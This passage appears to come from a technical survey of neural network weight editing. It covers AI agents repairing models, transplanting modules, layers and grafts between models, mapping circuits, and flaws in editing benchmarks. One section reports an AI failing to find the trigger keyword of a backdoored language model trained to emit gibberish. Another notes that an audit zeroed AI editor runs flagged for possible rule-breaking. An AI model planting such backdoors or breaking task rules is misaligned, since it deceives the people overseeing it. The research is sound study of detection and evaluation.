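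Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404 on the repairs, and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.571 on the nine it attempted. The other four repairs involved reasoning loops. Opus scored above zero on three of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on one, and the two weaker models that tried them never did. When repairing a language model, no editor did nearly as well as a solution fitted with gradients. The three Claude models were no better than chance at telling a difficult edit from an impossible one, where the network lacked the necessary knowledge.

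These results look much worse than those of Skianis and Likas, even though both studies used Opus 5.5. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since Skianis and Likas chose ones that the small model could already do from examples. They also reported side effects separately from accuracy. Marasini and colleagues restricted test runs more tightly and penalized their use.

Their scores may be too low, however. An automated audit gave zero to any run it flagged for possible rule-breaking, including 11 of Opus's 77, and nobody had yet reviewed those decisions. In half of the tasks, the reference solution used access that the editors didn't have, such as access to gradients. Marasini and colleagues did not test Astra, so their results don't contradict the Qwen repair, but they suggest that such repairs are far from routine.

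An edit's success also depends on the network being edited. Ropinski and Kranz asked Astra and Opus to correct image classifiers, for instance by stopping one from confusing two classes, and scored the edits by weighing success against side effects. The language models mostly changed the final layer, raising the target class's response to features that distinguished the problem images and lowering the wrong class's response to them. In one of the harder settings, Astra scored 0.46 and Opus 0.44. When Ropinski and Kranz simulated edits of this kind while training the classifier, the scores rose to 0.79 and 0.74. In four of their nine settings, classifiers trained without simulated edits were already easy to edit, and adding the simulation helped little on average.

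### Search or understanding?

Ahmed warns that an editor may raise a benchmark score by searching until something works, without understanding the network. One of the weight-reading tests gives some reason for concern. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 an image classifier whose four vehicle classes had been moved to different outputs. Opus correctly grouped those four outputs but named them according to the dataset's usual order, so all four names were wrong.

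Goworek and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a difference and explaining it. They gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra identified the altered model in all ten runs when the poisoned text was mixed in throughout training, and in seven of ten when the text came at the end, but it never identified the keyword.

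In both studies, however, the reader had only printed numbers and could not run code. An editor in a Python session can measure activations and test its ideas, as Astra did with Qwen. Failure to interpret raw weights is therefore weak evidence that an editor doesn't understand what it changes.

The runs that Skianis and Likas recorded show evidence of both search and understanding. They took 47 edits with a recognisable structure, such as the key-value unit, and applied only that structure. It kept at least 90% of the edit's accuracy in 37 cases, so it was usually what made the edit work. Gemini also had to work out why two edits clashed to repair its antonym units. On the other hand, a script that built the key-value unit by a fixed recipe averaged only 59%, and the editors differed from the script in that they dropped a design when it failed. Gemini also wrote its own copy of the model's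 code, which let it test candidate edits without using up its forward passes. In five of Gemini's runs, the recognisable unit was present but other changes made the edit work.

The editors also drew on earlier research. In 95 of 138 runs, they used the terms "task vector" or "function vector" unprompted, which fits Fazl Barez's suggestion that the ability comes from training on people's experiments. On this evidence, they work much as a researcher would, taking a known idea, measuring whether it applies and trying something else if it doesn't.

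How far an edit generalises still depends on what the editor chooses to test. When Skianis and Likas told Astra they would score its edits on four wordings, average accuracy on them rose from 32% to 78%, although accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. On five other wordings that Astra had not seen, its edits scored 20.9% and fine-tuning scored between 17.1% and 29.8%. The original model reached 79.9% on those five with examples in the prompt.

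## Moving components and circuits between models

An editor who wants a behaviour that another model already has can copy that model's weights instead of working out new ones. ROME has to search for a value vector, and Astra had to design its own changes, but copied weights already work in at least one network. They will work in the target model only if it gives them the same kind of inputs as the source model did and uses their outputs in the same way.

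### Why parts don't simply fit

Consider two tiny networks that both compute the absolute value |x|. The function relu keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Networks A and B each have two neurons and add their outputs. A has relu(x) in its first slot and relu(−x) in its second, and B has them in the opposite order. Copying A's first neuron into B's first slot overwrites relu(−x) and leaves B with two copies of relu(x). B now computes 2relu(x), so an input of −3 gives 0 instead of 3, and an input of 3 gives 6.

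Averaging the weights of the two original networks is even worse. A's first neuron multiplies its input by 1 and B's by −1, so the averaged neuron multiplies it by 0. The second neurons' input weights also average to 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

To copy safely, an editor first has to line up the neurons. Write a network as W₂ relu(W₁x), and let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

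(W₂Pᵀ) relu(PW₁x) = W₂ relu(W₁x)

Two models can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders. Ten neurons can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and a layer in a language model has thousands of neurons. Neurons can also differ in scale, because relu(2x)/2 equals relu(x). Copying the input weight of 2 but leaving the output weight at 1 instead of ½ would double the neuron's contribution.

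The residual stream adds a further mismatch. Suppose that model B represents everything as model A does, but with the whole stream rotated by a matrix R. A component from A that reads through W_in and writes through W_out then has to become

W_in Rᵀ and R W_out

In two dimensions, A might represent "plural" along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1). A neuron with input weights (1, 0) would detect plurals in A but would not respond to them in B unless someone changed those weights to (0, 1). There may be no R that exactly aligns two separately trained models.

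Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint mostly avoid these problems, because their neurons start in the same order and fine-tuning changes the weights gradually.

### Copying modules between related models

*Beyond Learning* describes the simplest procedure for related models. It treats each attention or MLP matrix as a separate module and leaves the embeddings, normalisation and output head unchanged.

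1. Pair each module in the source model with the target module that has the same name and shape.
2. Run both models on the task and record the average absolute value of each module's output at every generated token.
3. Rank the pairs by how much this average differs between the two models, and select the top K.
4. Copy the source's weights for those K modules into the target, then repeat with other values of K.

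Matching names and shapes ensures that the copied matrix fits into the slot, but its rows and columns may not mean the same thing in both models. The ranking is also crude because it compares only the average absolute values of a module's outputs. If a module outputs (1, −1) in one model and (−1, 1) in the other, the average is 1 in both, so the score is 0 even though the outputs are opposites. A high score shows only that a module's output differs in size, not that the module is responsible for the better performance.

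The researchers tested two pairs of models on 50 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. One pair was Phi-3-mini and its update, Phi-3.5-mini, and the other was Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. They tried five limits on answer length and five values of K, from 8 to 128. At each limit, they copied from the model that scored better. The table converts their percentages into numbers of correct answers and shows the best K for each limit.

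| Source → target | Token limit | Target before | Source | Target after | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 → Phi-3 | 32 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Phi-3 → Phi-3.5 | 64 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Phi-3 → Phi-3.5 | 128 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 64 |
| Phi-3 → Phi-3.5 | 256 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| Phi-3.5 → Phi-3 | 512 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemma base → tuned | 32 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 128 |
| Gemma tuned → base | 64 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
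| Gemma tuned → base | 128 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 64 |
| Gemma tuned → base | 256 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 64 |
| Gemma tuned → base | 512 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 64 |

The doubled score is the first row, in which Phi-3 rose from 6% to 12%, or from three correct answers to six. The researchers also express this as a recovery of 300%, using

recovery = 100 × (after − before) / (source − before)

The source had only one more correct answer than the target, so a gain of three answers is 300% of that gap. The researchers suggest that the copied modules and the rest of the target work better together than either model does alone. Chance is a simpler explanation, particularly since they chose K on the same 50 problems. The best of five attempts will often beat the starting score by an answer or two even if the transplant has no real effect.

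The length limits make the scores harder to interpret. Few models can work through a competition problem in 32 tokens, so at that limit the test partly measures how soon a model gives its final answer. Gemma's base model got five problems right with 32 tokens but three with 128 or more. The researchers had switched off random sampling, so a higher limit should only let the model continue the same text. It may have given some right answers and then kept writing until the scorer no longer accepted them. The researchers point out that the instruction-tuned model differs in answer format, answer length and when it stops writing. Its modules may therefore have improved the base model's answers in these ways without improving its mathematics.

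The best Gemma result at the longest limit was 14%, less than half of the source's 30%, and it required transplanting 64 modules. That is about a third of the total in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers with seven such matrices each. Phi-3-mini has 32 layers with four each, so K = 128 replaces all of them, and the best result at 128 tokens replaced half. These results only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that the ability is located in a few modules. The researchers did not compare their selection with randomly chosen modules. They also did not test any unrelated task, so it is unknown what else these transplants changed.

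### Grafting a few fine-tuned weights

A transplant can be far smaller when the source is a fine-tuned copy of the target. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of fine-tuned weights that would carry a new skill back into the original model. They call this grafting:

θ_grafted = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base

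The mask γ is 1 for each weight to copy and 0 for each weight to leave alone, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. To find the mask, the researchers start with the weights that changed most in fine-tuning, then use 100 steps of gradient descent to add or drop weights so that the grafted model does well on the task. Without this second stage, the method works much worse when the graft is small. The search needs task data to choose which weights to copy, but it never changes their values.

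In RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 100 million parameters, fewer than 8,500 grafted weights recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on most of the 13 tasks, which included judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases. With 4,096 training examples, the averages were as follows:

| Tasks | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, grafted | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
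|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 92.0% | 91.3% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Two sentences | 84.3% | 80.9% | 13.2 | 3.6 |

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The fine-tuned models were badly overconfident, but when Panigrahi and colleagues moved only the graft, most of the overconfidence did not transfer, which is a welcome side effect.

Grafted models also generalized better to unfamiliar data. The researchers tested a model fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question on a different task, judging whether one statement contradicts another. The grafted version scored about five percentage points higher than the fully fine-tuned one. When they instead retrained the same few thousand weights from their original values, accuracy rose on the training task but fell on unfamiliar ones, in one case from 80.1% to 66.4%. The advantage therefore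 depends on the values ordinary fine-tuning produced, as well as on the choice of weights.

To measure effects on other tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together and found a separate graft for each. The grafts barely overlapped, and each mostly helped its own task and a few similar ones. Combining the grafts for a group of tasks kept about 70% of the accuracy gained on those tasks. Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction. The graft for one paraphrase dataset helped with a second, but the second dataset's graft didn't help with the first.

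Not every fine-tuned model contains these small grafts. The main experiments used a plain form of gradient descent. Models fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a popular training algorithm that sets a separate step size for each weight, had no small graft that worked well. Penalizing the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning restored the small grafts, but an editor can't apply that penalty if someone else has already trained the source model.

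### Switching weights for one token at a time

A permanent graft acts on every token. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, made grafts that act only at chosen tokens. They load both the original model and a fine-tuned copy, and use the copy's weights at some positions in the prompt and the original weights at the others. Each run uses the copy's actual weights, but the change lasts only while the switching continues.

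Grafting a component allows a more precise test than patching the residual stream, because the component adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. If the right answer appears, the grafted weights must have contributed something, given the information already in the vector.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films, such as which actors had appeared together, and gave them prompts like "[actor] stars in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere else instead gave accuracy close to zero.

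Using fine-tuned weights at only one of the two places was sometimes enough. Gemma was correct 53% of the time with them only at the last token, and GPT-2 XL was correct 28% of the time with them only at the actor's name. A model can add the fact while reading the name, as Meng and colleagues proposed, or retrieve it just before answering. A transplant that includes only the components that add the fact at the name could miss part of the behaviour.

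To find the components behind the second route, the researchers used the fact that models usually learn a relation in only one direction. They trained one model on sentences with the two actors in a fixed order and another on both orders, then moved parts of the second model into the first at the last token. The attention output matrices and the MLP layers together recovered most of the missing direction. Leaving out the output matrices reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3, so the MLP layers alone were not sufficient even for recalling facts.

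The mixed models also sometimes gave most of their probability to common tokens such as "the", perhaps because the two sets of weights produced combinations of features that neither model had learned to handle. The scoring partly hides this fault, because an answer could count as correct as long as the name stayed in the top five, even if the model would have written "the".

### Swapping layers between a language model and a mathematics model

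Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, moved whole layers between models. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in languages that had no mathematics training data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics in English and another on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese.

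Mathematics training mainly changed the second half of the model's 32 layers, while language training mainly changed attention near the input and the output. The mathematics model kept its improvement when the researchers restored its first five and last two layers to their original values. Those layers were apparently free for another use, so the researchers replaced them with layers from the language model.

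The method can replace up to five layers at the bottom and two at the top, and it averages the two models' embeddings and output layers. It can also average a few layers at each boundary, in case one model's layers can't use the other's outputs. Averaging these boundary layers made no significant difference. Bandarkar and colleagues think the two copies had not trained long enough to diverge, and expect that longer training would make this step necessary.

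The table shows percentage scores on a translated set of school mathematics problems, averaged over nine pairings of fine-tuned models for each language. The swap uses the default settings, and the weight average uses the best settings the researchers tried.

| Language | Original model | Language model | Mathematics model | Weight average | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
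| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

The swap helped in the two languages in which the original model was weakest. In Bengali and Japanese, the mathematics model did better without it. Using the best settings for each language raised the Bengali score to 38.7%, but the Japanese score was still below the mathematics model's, at 40.1%. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that their Japanese model was poor, because its training had improved it little on other tests.

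After the Swahili swap, average accuracy on the English problems fell slightly, from the mathematics model's 66.2% to 64.7%, and the average over all languages in the test fell from 45.4% to 44.1%. Averaging the weights lowered the English score further, to 62.0%. The researchers checked for side effects much more broadly than *Beyond Learning* did. They also tested reading comprehension, translation, programming and general knowledge, and report that the results were about as good as before or better.

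Ordinary training did about as well as swapping. A single model fine-tuned on both the Swahili and mathematics data averaged 32.1% in Swahili, almost the same as the swap, and 46.0% over all languages, which was slightly better. The best swapped model scored 36.4%, compared with 32.8% for the best jointly trained model, but it was picked from nine models rather than three. The practical advantage of swapping is that different people can train the two models separately and combine them later.

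### Repairing a model with pasted activations

Activations can carry a behaviour between models too, but a successful paste doesn't show that the corresponding weights would work. In an exploratory experiment from August 2026, a researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that someone had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice and ran it alongside the original. At 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19, the original model's outputs replaced the fine-tuned model's. A language model that didn't know which answers came from which version then judged the answers to 36 medical questions:

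| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads pasted | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

The main check for side effects was a set of easy science questions, and accuracy on them stayed at 100%. However, the underlying scores for the right answers changed much more than when the researcher pasted 17 randomly chosen components. Similar pasting in a Llama model raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

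This repair needs both models in memory, and copying the heads' weights might not reproduce it. According to the researcher, the fine-tuning had adjusted MLP matrices. If it did not change the attention matrices, the 17 heads have identical weights in both models, and copying those weights would change nothing. The heads' outputs would then differ only because their inputs from earlier layers differ.

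### Inserting trained layers at a new position

The transplants described so far put each part back in the position it came from. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (Al-Zuraiqi, 2026) tried moving layers to other depths. The method takes three consecutive layers from about a third of the way up a model and trains them on their own between a frozen embedding layer and an output head. It then saves them as a file and inserts them into another model of the same family, at any depth. A further round of training adjusts the inserted layers together with either their immediate neighbours or two linear maps, called bridges, that convert the vectors entering and leaving them.

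In the 12-layer GPT-2, inserting the block near the bottom worked better (perplexity 3.5) than inserting it near the top (9.6). Inserting one block also worked better (4.2) than inserting three (18.9). Replacing the existing layers directly worked better than using bridges, by about a third.

The headline result is that transplantation gave up to 38.6 times lower perplexity than LoRA, but two sets of GPT-2 results in the paper disagree about this:

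| Method | Perplexity, main comparison | Perplexity, resource comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Transplanted layers | 17.3 | 28.0 (38.7 with bridges) |
| LoRA | 668.4 | 38.5 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 1,352.1 | 35.5 |

Both comparisons used 1,000 training samples. In the second, transplantation by direct replacement has a modest advantage over LoRA, but transplantation with bridges has none. Some other figures are hard to believe. For example, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) reached a perplexity of 1.00 after a transplant, which would mean it predicted practically every token with certainty. No model can do that on unseen encyclopaedia text, so the test probably included training text or trivially predictable padding.

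Al-Zuraiqi measured side effects only as perplexity on text from another domain. Compared with the original domain, perplexity was 31% higher for GPT-2 and 74% higher for TinyLlama. For a 20-billion-parameter model it was 84% lower (1,879, compared with 11,932), which Al-Zuraiqi attributes to better generalisation in large models. But a perplexity of 11,932 means the model could barely predict text in the original domain, so the lower figure in the other domain is not evidence of successful transfer.

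The further training also limits what the results can show about transplantation, because it changes the inserted layers and so could repair a poor fit or teach the model the new domain again. It also needs suitable text, which weakens the claim that an organisation could pass on its expertise as a file that the recipient uses without training data. The paper reports no tests of transplants between model families, and early trials with two models built differently from GPT-2 went badly.

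### Mapping circuits from one model to another

Components in models of different sizes don't match one to one, so a circuit can't be copied directly from one model to the other. It may still be possible to predict where a circuit lies in a large model from its location in a small one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) learn a map that does this in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. The method copies no weights and leaves the target model unchanged, so there are no lasting side effects to measure.

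They begin with a score for how important each attention head and MLP layer in the small model is to a task. If s_S is the list of scores, the predicted scores for the large model are

s_L = s_S W

W is a table with one row for each component of the small model and one column for each component of the large one. For Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, it has 528 rows and 700 columns. A sigmoid function σ then turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the large model's normal activation to keep:

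activation = m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupted, where m = σ(s_L)

Suppose the small model has two components with scores 2 and 0, and the first row of W is (1.5, −1). The predicted scores are 3 and −2, so m is 0.95 for the large model's first component and 0.12 for its second. The first stays almost intact, and the second takes most of its activation from the corrupted prompt. Without needing to know the large model's true circuit, Shao and colleagues adjust W until the model's predictions stay close to normal while the average m is small.

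The measure averages a circuit's faithfulness over many circuit sizes, and a random map W scores 0.25. The trained W predicted circuits in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from those in the 1-billion-parameter model. On tasks W had not been trained on, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44, while circuits the researchers found directly in the larger model averaged 0.38. Scrambling the small model's scores removed most or all of the advantage over the random map on nearly every task, so the information came from the small model's circuit.

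The map did much worse for other pairs of models. The table shows results on multiple-choice questions, using the researchers' best training settings for each pair. They report the ratio of predicted to direct scores, which includes the 0.25 or so that a random map would get. The last column subtracts the random score before taking the ratio.

| Models | Predicted | Direct | Reported ratio | Ratio above random |
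|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Direct search did worst in the one case where the predicted circuit fully succeeded, so that success was measured against a weak baseline. For the Qwen models, the map found hardly more than a random map did, even though both models came from the same family. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports that circuits are most similar within a model family, but Shao and colleagues' results suggest that this similarity isn't enough to locate a circuit.

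Results are more encouraging in vision models. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, train a single set of sparse features to describe the computations of two large image classifiers. They find the circuit of features that each model uses to recognise a class, such as "rabbit", and keep the features that appear in both circuits. A few hundred shared features per pair of models gave 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but appeared in only one model's circuit, so two models can represent the same concept and still rely on it differently.

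Thasarathan and colleagues also used the shared features to transfer a class from one model to the other without any gradient steps in the second, though learning the features requires training. A clean transplant would also have to leave the second model's recognition of its other classes unchanged.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues solve the matching problem by training a weight-sparse model to fit an ordinary dense model. Before every attention and MLP layer, they train a bridge between the two, with an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. During training, they run hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and they adjust the sparse model until the hybrids' predictions nearly match the dense model's.

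A researcher can then find a readable part of the sparse model and use it to control the dense one. In the first of two tests, Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a Python string that began with a double quotation mark. One channel in the sparse model recorded the type of quotation mark. They shifted this channel's value towards the one it takes for a single quotation mark, passed the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

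The second test used Python's rule that a line starting with "while" ends in a colon. The researchers gave the model "return True", which needs no colon, and shifted a channel towards its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quotation mark had in the first test. The researchers describe both results as at least partly successful edits of the dense model's representations.

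These bridges transfer only changes in activations. To make the effect permanent, an editor would still have to find weights for the dense model that produce the same shift.

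## Checking that the intended change is real

An editor can produce new weights from a formula, a training run or another model, but has to check the result in the same way each time. A model can give the new answer when prompted and still contradict itself a sentence later, so researchers have gradually added harder tests:

| Test | Example | A pass |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt (efficacy) | "The Space Needle is in downtown" | "Paris" |
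| Paraphrase (generalisation) | "Which city has the Space Needle?" | "Paris" |
| Free generation | The same question, with no limit on the answer | "Paris", and nothing that contradicts it |
| Negation | "The Space Needle is not in" | Anything but "Paris" |
| True or false | "The Space Needle is in Paris." | "True" |
| Implied fact | "Which country has the Space Needle?" | "France" |
| Recovery, after a removal | New prompts, changes inside the model, retraining | The old answer doesn't return |

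### What counts as the right answer

CounterFact's usual measure of efficacy counts an edit as a success if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. An edit from "Seattle" to "Paris" succeeds with "Paris" at 2% and "Seattle" at 1%, even if the model would write "the". A stricter measure requires the model to produce the new answer. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues scored the same edits both ways. On one dataset, AlphaEdit's efficacy on Qwen2.5-7B was 86.7% by the first measure and 42.0% by the second. The efficacy of EMMET, another batch editor, fell from 62.6% to 10.8%.

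*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail a further problem with scoring answers of several tokens. Most editing studies use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, whatever it would have written itself. Suppose the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each word as one token, and the edited model would begin its answer with "Albert". It gets the first token wrong, but given "Wilhelm" it may well predict "Conrad", and given "Wilhelm Conrad" it may well predict "Röntgen". It would then score two-thirds, even though its own answer would have been wrong from the first word.

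The usual test also stops the model's answer at the length of the correct one, so it misses anything the model would have added.

To measure these effects, the researchers built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets. They edited Llama-3-8B on a sample of 3,000, one question at a time, and changed the scoring step by step. In the table, each row keeps the changes above it:

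| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Put task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Stop supplying the correct tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

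Teacher forcing inflates every score, but cutting the answer short inflates it more for every method except GRACE. For ROME, teacher forcing adds 7.9 points and cutting the answer short adds 22.7. When edited models were allowed to finish their answers, they often repeated the answer over and over or added something irrelevant or false. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model gave the target answer, "April 1st", then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

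An answer that repeats the right name still contains it, so the last row partly measures whether the model can finish cleanly. Without the task instructions, fine-tuning scored only 20.2% on answers that ran to their natural end, and the instructions can hardly have taught the model any facts. The exact figures are also uncertain. When the researchers made edits for all 10,467 questions that Llama-3-8B had originally got wrong, ROME scored 69.1% and MEMIT 64.9% under realistic conditions. Sampling error can't explain how far these scores are above those in the table, so some other setting probably differed.

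The study reports an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. That average covers six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, including GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), which store edits in added modules and leave the original weights unchanged. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, so it is fairer to say that a single edit with either of these methods gives a usable answer somewhat more than half the time.

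Paraphrased prompts are even harder. Under the usual test with Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 99.9% on CounterFact's edited prompts but 42.2% on its paraphrases. Meng and colleagues reported 96.4% on paraphrases, but they used a different model and the looser test, which compares probabilities.

Some edited models state the new fact and then take it back. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) calls this pattern "epistemic dissonance" and uses a language model to detect it. It counts only answers that assert the new fact, explicitly deny it and never return to it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) instead pressures the model. One of its prompts questions the new answer, states the old fact, includes an apology as if the model had already conceded, and asks again. Unedited models also give in to confident users, so an edited model that gives way here isn't necessarily badly edited.

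### Negated questions

An edit could pass most of these tests just by linking a name to an answer. To detect this, Liu and colleagues used prompts for which the new answer would be wrong. They tested nine related methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on two models, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After this edit, they prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and counted how often it continued with "English". They also tried the reverse, editing with "is not English" and testing with "is".

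These are MEMIT's results on Llama 3 8B. The first three columns of figures show how often the model produced the edit's target exactly, and the last shows how often it accepted the new fact in a true-or-false question:

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Accepted as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
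| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 60.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. The last row doesn't fit that conclusion, because the model edited with MEMIT rarely gave the new answer after "is not", and the rate was also below 9% for the other eight methods. The new answer was still more probable than the old one in 80.3% of MEMIT's cases. On the other three datasets, the methods clearly fail by either measure.

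They explain this by comparing editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. The search for a value vector favors any vector that makes "English" likely, and it never includes a case in which "English" would be wrong. It can therefore find a vector that makes the word more likely without giving the model the fact.

The position of the edit can't fully explain the problem. The same correction takes effect at "Darrieux" whether "is" or "is not" follows, but by Meng and colleagues' account, the model also recalls its original facts at the subject's last token. The problem depends on whether later layers can treat the new vector as representing a mother tongue, which they can affirm or deny, or only as a push towards "English". The second seems more likely, since most edits made with "is not English" also made the model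 say "English" after "is".

This experiment lacks a comparison with the unedited model. If that model already continued "is not" with "French", the weakness existed before the edit. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models misjudge negated text without any editing, and that using AlphaEdit to add 1,000 negated facts improved their judgments only slightly. The experiment also lacks a comparison with fine-tuning, so it can't separate the effects of changing weights from those of fitting one vector, at one token, to affirmative prompts.

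The evidence therefore counts against edits that link a subject token to an answer. It has little bearing on subtracting a task vector or projecting out a direction, because neither makes such a link. AI-written edits failed on new wordings for a different reason: they mostly detected the format of the prompt. The shortcut argument could still apply to any method that rewards an answer without giving the model examples where that answer is wrong. An obvious remedy would be to include negated prompts when searching for the value vector. BOUND, the method for removing invented package names, already trains the model both toward wanted answers and away from unwanted ones.

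The true-or-false results also need care because the correct response is always "true", so a model that had started agreeing with everything would score perfectly. EMMET may have had this effect on Qwen2.5-7B. After EMMET's MQuAKE edits, the model produced only 38.2% of the new answers but accepted 74.1% of them as true, compared with 11.9% to 16.8% accepted after edits by the other eight methods. The low scores are harder to dismiss. After MEMIT's CounterFact edits, Qwen stated 93.4% of the new answers when prompted but accepted only 37.3% of them as true.

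### Facts that follow from the edit

In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of about 5,000 edits. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also treat him as Lily-Rose Depp's sibling. The benchmark also includes two-step questions, questions that use other names for the subject, and facts that should not change. The editing methods they tested did not consistently change related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

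This failure is unsurprising given how ROME writes a fact. A model may have learned separately that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that it is in the United States. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model produce "Paris", and the search does not reward "France". The edit may also have little effect when a question describes the tower without naming it.

Later work has made progress on this problem, mostly by having the model reason. CoT2Edit, the method in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), trains models to reason through edited facts step by step. In tests on three models and five datasets, it beat ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and other methods on nearly every measure, and it did better on paraphrases and multi-step questions. This result, like the one for stating a fact in the prompt, suggests that models handle a fact's consequences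 better when they can reason from it than when an edit only changes what they recall.

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. Zhang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the new answer for failures on multi-step questions, and developed MEMIT-LTI, a variant of MEMIT, to reduce this overfitting. In Liu and colleagues' CounterFact tests on Llama 3 8B, MEMIT-LTI still gave the new answer after "is not" in 66.9% of cases, only slightly less than MEMIT's 69.4%. Its true-or-false score was lower than MEMIT's, at 54.4%.

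### Erased or only suppressed?

A removal needs a different kind of test, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The knowledge may have been erased, meaning that the weights no longer contain it and the model would have to learn it again, or it may only be suppressed, meaning that the weights still contain it but something keeps it out of the answer.

Suppose a matrix W turns the key k into a value v that leads to a dangerous answer. An editor could erase the association by changing W so that Wk = 0, or leave W alone and make a later layer add −v whenever k appears. Both edits give the same final output, but with the second, anything that disables the later layer brings v back.

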